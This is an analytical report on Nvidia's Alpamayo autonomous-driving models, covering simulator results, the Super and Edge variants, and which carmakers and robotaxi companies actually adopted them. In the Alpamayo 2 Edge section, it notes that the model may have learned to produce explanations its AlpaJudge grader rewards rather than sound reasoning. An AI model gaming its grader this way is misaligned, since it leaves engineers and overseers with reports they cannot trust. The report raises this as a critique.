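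The model also improved in two simulators it had not trained in. Over the two stages of training, its pass rate rose from 11% to 56% in Odyssey and from 3% to 47% in HUGSIM. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered these rates by 14 and 15 points. In a related study of openpilot, Gao and colleagues found that training in AlpaSim raised the average scene score by 0.319, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with training on recordings alone.

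These results support the idea behind AlpaGym but not its method. The openpilot researchers used DAgger, in which a teacher supplies the correct path for each position the model reaches. AlpaGym supplies only a score, so the model has to find the better path by trial and error. This is harder, especially when a bad decision leads to a crash several seconds later.

Models trained in AlpaSim should also be tested elsewhere, because part of a gain measured in AlpaSim may come from adapting to that simulator. In the same turning test, Alpamayo 1.5 passed 66% of turns in AlpaSim, 42% in HUGSIM and 28% in Odyssey, while replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100%. Other models also did best in the simulator their developers had used for training or testing.

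### Alpamayo 2 Super

Nvidia announced a larger teacher, Alpamayo 2 Super, together with AlpaGym. A heading in the press release (Nvidia, 2026) called the model "now available", but its weights came out on 4 August. The release also gave the model's size as 32 billion parameters, but the model card, Nvidia's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026), shows that this counts only the backbone and that the action expert brings the total to 34 billion.

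Nvidia trained it on about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million reasoning traces, compared with 80,000 hours and 3 million for Alpamayo 1.5. It can use up to seven cameras, which gives it a view to the sides and rear. With all seven, it needs about 72 gigabytes of memory, more than DRIVE AGX Thor has.

Nvidia tested both models on the same samples and scenes:

| Measure | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
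|---|---|---|
| minADE (lower is better) | 0.916 m | 0.911 m |
| AlpaSim score (higher is better) | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 1.50 ± 0.13 |
| Reasoning about unusual scenes (higher is better) | 0.414 | 0.433 |
| LingoQA (higher is better) | 74.2 | 79.2 |

The new model has more than three times as many parameters, and its closest path is 5 millimetres nearer to the human driver's, an improvement of half a percent. In the simulator it drove 9% farther between failures, but the error bars overlap, so this could be chance. The clearest gain is in answering questions. Nvidia has claimed that the model came first in every driving benchmark the company ran, but GPT-5.5 is ahead on unusual scenes in Nvidia's own table.

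Alpamayo 2 Super's simulator score may not reflect its wider camera view. Nvidia's published settings for running the model in AlpaSim use the same four cameras as Alpamayo 1.5, none of which faces backwards. If Nvidia used these settings for the score, it does not measure how much the rear cameras help with merging or changing lanes.

The larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, is more useful as a labelling tool. It can produce meta-actions, which are short statements of intent such as "yield". Conventional planning programs can use these directly, and developers can use them to search recordings for a particular manoeuvre. Nvidia tested the meta-actions on 94,000 private clips and scored them by their overlap with reference labels. If the reference and the model each mark 100 clips as "yield" and agree on 75, the overlap is 75 out of the 125 clips marked by either, or 60%. The model scored 75%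 for steering, 62% for speed and 74% for lane decisions.

It can also draw a box around the cyclist or lorry that a label refers to, so a person checking the label can see which one it is. Its boxes overlapped with the reference boxes by 0.71 on average, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL, a general model of similar size.

Nvidia gives Alpamayo 2 Super a similarity score of 0.652 and Qwen3-VL a score of 0.450, both for answering questions and for writing reasoning labels. Two different tests are unlikely to produce the same pair of scores, so one pair is probably a copying error.

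When the model writes reasoning labels, it is normally given the path the car took. For clips without a recorded path, Nvidia suggests having the model predict one and then explain it as if it had been recorded. If the prediction is wrong, the label will give reasons for a path the driver didn't take.

For a developer who only needs example paths, Alpamayo 1.5 costs less to run and scores nearly as well. Nvidia recommends the older models for distillation because they are more cost-efficient.

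### Alpamayo 2 Edge

In November 2026, Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a member of the family built to run inside a car. Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes the model, which has 2 billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on DRIVE AGX Thor to turn camera images into a path. That allows five or six decisions per second. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.2 to 2.6 metres during each decision.

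This is at least 20 times faster than the unmodified Alpamayo 1.5 on Jetson Thor, though the two computers aren't identical. It is still slower than the 99 milliseconds reported in the 2025 paper, even though the model is small and Nvidia tuned it for this chip.

Most of the saving comes from the small backbone, Cosmos 3 Edge. Nvidia also uses TensorRT, its software for running networks efficiently, and a draft model that predicts several tokens at a time, much like the one in *FlashDrive*.

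Alpamayo 2 Edge also writes a reasoning trace only when it needs one. On an empty motorway it can go straight to the path, while at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic it can write out its reasons first. Nvidia had proposed this in the 2025 paper. But the model has to recognise that a situation is unusual before it starts to reason. If it mistakes the police officer for an ordinary pedestrian, it may skip the reasoning in a scene that needs it. Engineers also get no text to inspect for the decisions it treats as routine.

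A small model tends to lose some of its reasoning ability, so Nvidia used AlpaJudge, the grader from its public competition, to choose training examples and reward good explanations. A second version of AlpaJudge works without a reference explanation, so developers can grade clips that nobody has labelled. A high grade from AlpaJudge is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is good, because AlpaJudge helped train the model, which may have just learned to produce explanations that AlpaJudge grades highly.

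Nvidia then trained Alpamayo 2 Edge in AlpaGym and reports that this improved its driving in simulation by 48.9% over the best version without this training. The result is evidence that AlpaGym can help a small model a great deal, but it doesn't show that Alpamayo 2 Edge drives better than Alpamayo 1.5, or that AlpaGym would improve the larger model by as much.

Alpamayo 2 Edge is also the basis for Nvidia's first Alpamayo model for robots, released on 3 December (Nvidia, 2026). The model, which doesn't build on Alpamayo 1.5, follows written instructions to guide humanoid and other robots through buildings and outdoor areas.

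## Which carmakers and robotaxi companies planned to use it

In the press release announcing Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia named many carmakers and ride-hailing companies but linked only one of their programmes, a planned robotaxi fleet for Uber, to Alpamayo. It referred to its "Alpamayo open models" in general, not to version 1.5. The other companies were building on DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's computers and sensors for cars.

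In October 2026, Volvo Cars, Mercedes-Benz and the ride-hailing company Bolt announced plans to use the Alpamayo Stack, which is Nvidia's complete driving software rather than the downloadable model. By early December, no carmaker had publicly confirmed that a car on sale used a model distilled from Alpamayo 1.5.

### The companies in the March press release

In its headline of 16 March, Nvidia announced that BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan were adopting Hyperion for Level 4 vehicles. The text below it is more specific:

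| Company | Product | Nvidia's wording | Linked to Alpamayo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYD, Geely | DRIVE Hyperion | "developing next-generation level 4 AV programs" | No |
| Nissan | DRIVE Hyperion | "powered by Wayve software" | No |
| Isuzu, TIER IV | DRIVE AGX Thor chip | "collaborating on L4 autonomous bus development" | No |
| Bolt, Grab, Lyft | DRIVE Hyperion | "leveraging NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion" | No |
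| Uber | DRIVE Hyperion and DRIVE AV | "will tap into NVIDIA Alpamayo open models" | Yes |

Nvidia states on its reference page that Wayve, Nissan's software supplier, is not an Alpamayo partner and appears in Alpamayo material only because it created the LingoQA test. Nvidia doesn't name the driving software for the BYD and Geely programmes. BYD and Geely engineers may well have tried Alpamayo, but the press release is no evidence that they did.

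Isuzu and TIER IV, a Japanese self-driving startup, were using the DRIVE AGX Thor chip for their bus project. The chip is only one part of Hyperion, so the commitment is smaller than the headline suggests. Nvidia's summary at the top of the release also lists TIER IV among companies developing robotaxis, although the text describes buses.

The release also names companies that use other Nvidia products. Ten, including Lucid, were joining a laboratory that inspects the safety of AI systems in cars. Porsche Research appears as a customer of a company that uses NuRec, Nvidia's software for rebuilding recorded streets in 3D. Neither connection shows that a company had adopted Alpamayo. Two days after the release, TechInsights warned in an analyst's note, *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Gathers Momentum* (2026), that the full picture was "more nuanced than the partner list alone suggests".

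IAA Mobility's *Nvidia Massively Expands Global Partner Network for Level 4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Hyundai also announced plans at GTC to offer driver assistance based on Nvidia's technology, starting at Level 2. Motional, the robotaxi company of the group that includes Hyundai and Kia, was exploring a wider partnership with Nvidia for Level 4 cars. The article doesn't connect either plan with Alpamayo.

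Motional has since begun carrying Uber customers without a driver, as Broderick (2026) reported on 2 December in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. The launch is not evidence that an Alpamayo model is driving passengers, because Motional already had Level 4 technology in March, when a wider partnership with Nvidia was only a possibility.

### Uber's plan for 28 cities

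Uber and Nvidia plan a fleet of robotaxis that run entirely on DRIVE AV, Nvidia's driving software. The fleet is due to start in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 and to reach 28 cities on four continents by 2028. In its March announcement, Nvidia didn't say how many cars the fleet will have or which carmakers will build them.

If the deadline is the end of 2028, the companies will have only 18 to 24 months after the first launch to add 26 cities, or about one every three to four weeks. In each city, according to Outlook Business' *Uber, Nvidia Plan Robotaxi Rollout Across 28 Cities Next Year*, they will first send out cars to gather data on local roads, then operate under human supervision, and only then remove the driver. The first cars in a city may therefore still have a person behind the wheel.

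Nvidia and Uber have described Alpamayo's role in different ways. Nvidia wrote in its own release that the fleet would "tap into" the open models to speed up development and deployment. That could mean using Alpamayo in a data centre to label recordings or train a smaller model, as Nvidia recommends. The two companies' joint announcement of the same day, *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities*, called Hyperion and Alpamayo "central to this deployment". The local station KFGO went further, reporting that the vehicles would run on Hyperion "along with Alpamayo".

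The joint announcement also calls the Level 4 software "proprietary", so the cars will not simply run the open model. Most likely, Nvidia's closed software will drive them, and Alpamayo models will help train it or supply a smaller model inside it. None of these descriptions mentions version 1.5.

As of early December 2026, the fleet was still a plan, and its first deadline was up to seven months away. Some preparation was under way. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Nvidia's October conference in Berlin, describes a "data factory" that Uber and Nvidia are developing to sort and process driving recordings.

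The driverless Uber robotaxis that people in the Bay Area may already have seen belong to a different programme. Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, reported in November that Uber was testing Lucid cars with software from Nuro, another self-driving company. The tests are taking place in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, according to Focal News' *Uber Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Bay Area* (2026), and Uber plans to open the service to the public in early 2027. The Nvidia fleet is due in the same area at about the same time, so news reports could easily confuse the two.

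The same could happen in Los Angeles, where Uber and Volkswagen planned to introduce self-driving ID. Buzz vans from 2026. S&P Global (2026) also lists a Tokyo pilot with Nissan and Wayve and a service in Zagreb with Pony.ai and Verne. Uber works with many suppliers of driving software, so a new Uber robotaxi is little evidence that Alpamayo is in use unless the company names the software.

### Interest from Lucid, JLR, Uber and Berkeley DeepDrive

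When Nvidia launched Alpamayo at the CES trade show in January, it said only that Lucid, JLR (the maker of Jaguar and Land Rover), Uber and Berkeley DeepDrive (a university research group) were "showing interest" in the model. Each supplied a quotation for the press release, but none of the three companies committed to using it.

Kai Stepper, then in charge of driver assistance and autonomous driving at Lucid, called simulation, datasets and reasoning models "important elements of the evolution" without naming Alpamayo. JLR's Thomas Müller praised Nvidia for "open-sourcing models like Alpamayo" and giving developers new tools, but mentioned no plans at JLR. Uber's Sarfraz Maredia wrote that Alpamayo "creates exciting new opportunities for the industry".

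Wei Zhan, co-director of Berkeley DeepDrive, came closest to announcing actual use. He wrote that Alpamayo's release "will enable us to train at unprecedented scale", but this is a plan for research rather than for a product on the road.

All four statements also predate Alpamayo 1.5 by more than two months. At most, they show interest in Alpamayo 1 and the tools around it. The March plan turned Uber's interest into a programme with dates. Lucid became involved later through Bolt, which chose Nvidia's software for cars it will buy from Lucid. JLR has joined a group around Halos Safe, a new Nvidia framework for collecting safety evidence, but that isn't a decision to use an Alpamayo model.

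### How the Hyperion and Alpamayo lists got mixed up

IAA Mobility lists BYD, Geely, Nissan, Isuzu and TIER IV with their Nvidia hardware, then says that "the combination of the Hyperion platform and Nvidia Alpamayo models" lets vehicles perceive their surroundings and act safely. A reader could easily conclude that all five companies had chosen Alpamayo, but Nissan's cars will run Wayve's software.

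Nvidia is partly to blame for IAA Mobility's sentence, which closely follows the wording of a quotation in the March release. Just before the list of carmakers, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, credits "the NVIDIA Hyperion platform and our Alpamayo open reasoning models" together with making Level 4 driving possible.

By August, Nvidia was trying to separate Alpamayo's partners from those for its DRIVE hardware. On its reference page, it names the four organisations from CES as the ones connected with Alpamayo and gives a much longer list of DRIVE hardware partners, including General Motors, Toyota, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars, Hyundai and BYD. It tells writers not to "import the DRIVE partner roster into Alpamayo copy" and corrects the claim that Foxconn, Lucid and VinFast are Alpamayo customers. Those companies had chosen Hyperion, and of the three, only Lucid appears in Alpamayo material.

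Only Lucid and JLR appear on both lists on Nvidia's page. Uber should too, because Nvidia announced in March that Uber's fleet would use Hyperion and draw on Alpamayo.

Nvidia is more careful on this page than in its press releases about what counts as adoption. It distinguishes interest from "confirmed production deployment" and warns against treating downloads as evidence of production use.

### From DRIVE AV to the Alpamayo Stack

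The distinction became harder to keep in the autumn, when Nvidia also began to use the name Alpamayo for its complete driving software, until then called DRIVE AV. On a product page from August, Nvidia describes this software as a conventional, safety-certified program for perception and planning alongside an end-to-end AI system. Ali Kani, who heads Nvidia's automotive business, gave a similar account to Turing Post, which identifies the AI system as Alpamayo and the safety system as Halos.

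The same web address later led to a description of Alpamayo instead, where Nvidia uses the name for two things. The Alpamayo Open Platform consists of the open models (including Alpamayo 1.5), simulation tools and datasets. The Alpamayo Stack is "full-stack driving software" that runs on Hyperion with Halos safety technology.

The Alpamayo Stack is probably DRIVE AV under a new name, since the two share a web address and have the same design. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, describes the Stack as combining reasoning AI with classical perception and planning. If Nvidia did rename it, the August reference page went out of date quickly, because it lists "Alpamayo is NVIDIA's self-driving stack" as a common error.

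A headline about a company "using Alpamayo" may mean that its engineers downloaded an open model and trained a smaller one from it, or that the company arranged for Nvidia to supply the finished driving software. In the second case, Nvidia decides which model goes into the car, and it may choose one that doesn't descend from Alpamayo 1.5, such as the newer Alpamayo 2 Edge.

### Bolt, Volvo and the other October partners

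Bolt chose Nvidia's hardware months before it chose the driving software. In March, it was one of the companies using Hyperion. IAA Mobility said Nvidia would supply the technology and Bolt would supply its fleet data in exchange. In September, Bolt agreed with Lucid on at least 25,000 self-driving vehicles for Europe, also built around Hyperion. Lambert points out that nobody said at the time who would write the driving software. Bolt picked the Alpamayo Stack on 21 October.

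Bolt and Nvidia plan to begin in Madrid in 2027 with cars that carry no passengers and collect data to adapt and test the software for European roads. Even this needs approval from regulators. Germany and France are the next key markets. Bolt hasn't said which Lucid model it will use, and Lucid has postponed until 2027 the first car on the platform intended for the deal. Lucid's robotaxis for Uber run on competing software from Nuro.

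Volvo Cars has also confirmed plans to use the Alpamayo Stack, Hyperion and the Halos operating system, first in one of its next-generation models (Anderson, 2026, *Future Volvos Will Have Door To Door Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia*). Its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, described the partnership as combining Volvo's safety knowledge with Nvidia's AI. Volvo wants the cars to handle motorways, city traffic and parking (Evertiq, 2026, *Volvo Cars expands Nvidia partnership for automated driving*). It plans to introduce "eyes-off" driving (Level 3) gradually, followed by "mind-off" driving.

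Volvo has given no timing more specific than within the decade. Automotive Business' *Volvo Cars usará tecnologia da NVIDIA em próximos veículos* (2026) describes the system as one that Volvo and Nvidia have yet to develop.

Three other projects presented in Berlin involve Alpamayo less or not at all. Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles showed its self-driving ID. Buzz, running on Hyperion, as a base for various driving systems. TIER IV and the Technical University of Munich plan to use Hyperion for self-driving public transport in Germany. Einride, a Swedish developer of self-driving lorries, uses Hyperion for the next version of its own software. According to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, Einride combines Hyperion with Halos, Alpamayo and Nvidia's Cosmos models "for training and validation".

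Einride's plan most closely matches the development role Nvidia recommends for the open models, but Potter doesn't say which Alpamayo model Einride uses or how much that model contributes.

### Mercedes-Benz and the CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the strongest candidate for a car on sale that uses Alpamayo. Anderson calls it the first car to launch with the Alpamayo Stack, while Converge Digest, in an article about Alpamayo 1, says it runs on DRIVE AV. The two accounts are consistent if the Stack is DRIVE AV under a new name, but it is unclear from them whether the CLA contains an Alpamayo model.

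Nvidia's pages conflict on whether cars with DRIVE AV already have an Alpamayo model. On its August page for DRIVE AV, Nvidia wrote that the Alpamayo model "is deployed on the E2E stack", which suggests that a car with DRIVE AV has some version of it. But on the reference page from the same month, Nvidia listed Mercedes only as a DRIVE partner and wrote that the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models were still to come. The DRIVE AV page may describe the latest version of the software, and cars already sold may have had an older one.

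Mercedes could in principle add a distilled model to existing CLAs through an over-the-air update, because their operating system, MB.OS, can receive new driving functions that way. The first production vehicles with such a model might then be cars that people already own.

The CLA offers driver assistance, not Level 4 autonomy. Mercedes and Nvidia developed MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which helps with city driving from one address to another. In October, the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported that Mercedes expected German approval for this city function soon.

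Mercedes and Nvidia extended their partnership on 16 October. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, reports that the new agreement covers Hyperion, the Alpamayo Stack and Halos, and that the long-term aims include driverless chauffeur-style cars. Jörg Burzer, the Mercedes technology chief, called Nvidia "our most important strategic partner in automated driving". The companies named no car models and gave no dates beyond "the next decade".

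Carmakers may also decide against such plans for commercial reasons, even when they have suitable technology. Anderson notes that Mercedes and BMW obtained European approval for eyes-off systems in 2026, then paused work on them because costs were high and customers showed little interest.

### Expected dates and the situation in December 2026

On its August reference page, Nvidia expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models "around late 2026 or early 2027". It didn't name the carmaker or the teacher model. By early December, that period had begun, but the programmes publicly connected with Alpamayo were mostly still in development:

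| Company | Product | Wording | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | No Alpamayo model confirmed for its own use | "showing interest" | 5 January | Due to supply cars for Bolt's fleet |
| JLR | No Alpamayo model confirmed | "showing interest" | 5 January | No Alpamayo car announced |
| Uber | DRIVE AV on Hyperion, with help from Alpamayo open models | "will tap into" | 16 March | First launch due by the end of June 2027 |
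| Mercedes-Benz | Alpamayo Stack on Hyperion | "most important strategic partner" | 16 October | CLA on sale with driver assistance; no date for Level 4 |
| Volvo Cars | Alpamayo Stack on Hyperion | Will use it in a next-generation model | Mid-October | In development |
| Bolt | Alpamayo Stack in Lucid cars | Chosen for at least 25,000 vehicles | 21 October | Data collection planned for 2027 |
| Einride | Alpamayo alongside its own software | "for training and validation" | October | In development |

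Potter wrote in late October that none of the projects shown in Berlin was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads. Most of these companies are also unlikely to be first because of their dates: Bolt will still be collecting data in 2027, Volvo has promised only a future model, and Uber's first deadline falls at or after the end of Nvidia's period. A new version of the software in a Mercedes fits the dates best, although neither company has confirmed that Nvidia meant this.

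The first carmaker probably also had a close relationship with Nvidia well before August, because under the early licence it would have needed a separate agreement to sell such a car. A company that started after Nvidia relaxed the terms in the summer would have had only a few months to train a small model, test it and get it approved.

Carmakers could be using Alpamayo 1.5 in ways they haven't announced, such as sorting recordings, writing labels or checking a smaller model's paths. The finished car would show no sign of this, and the current licence would not require the company to disclose it.
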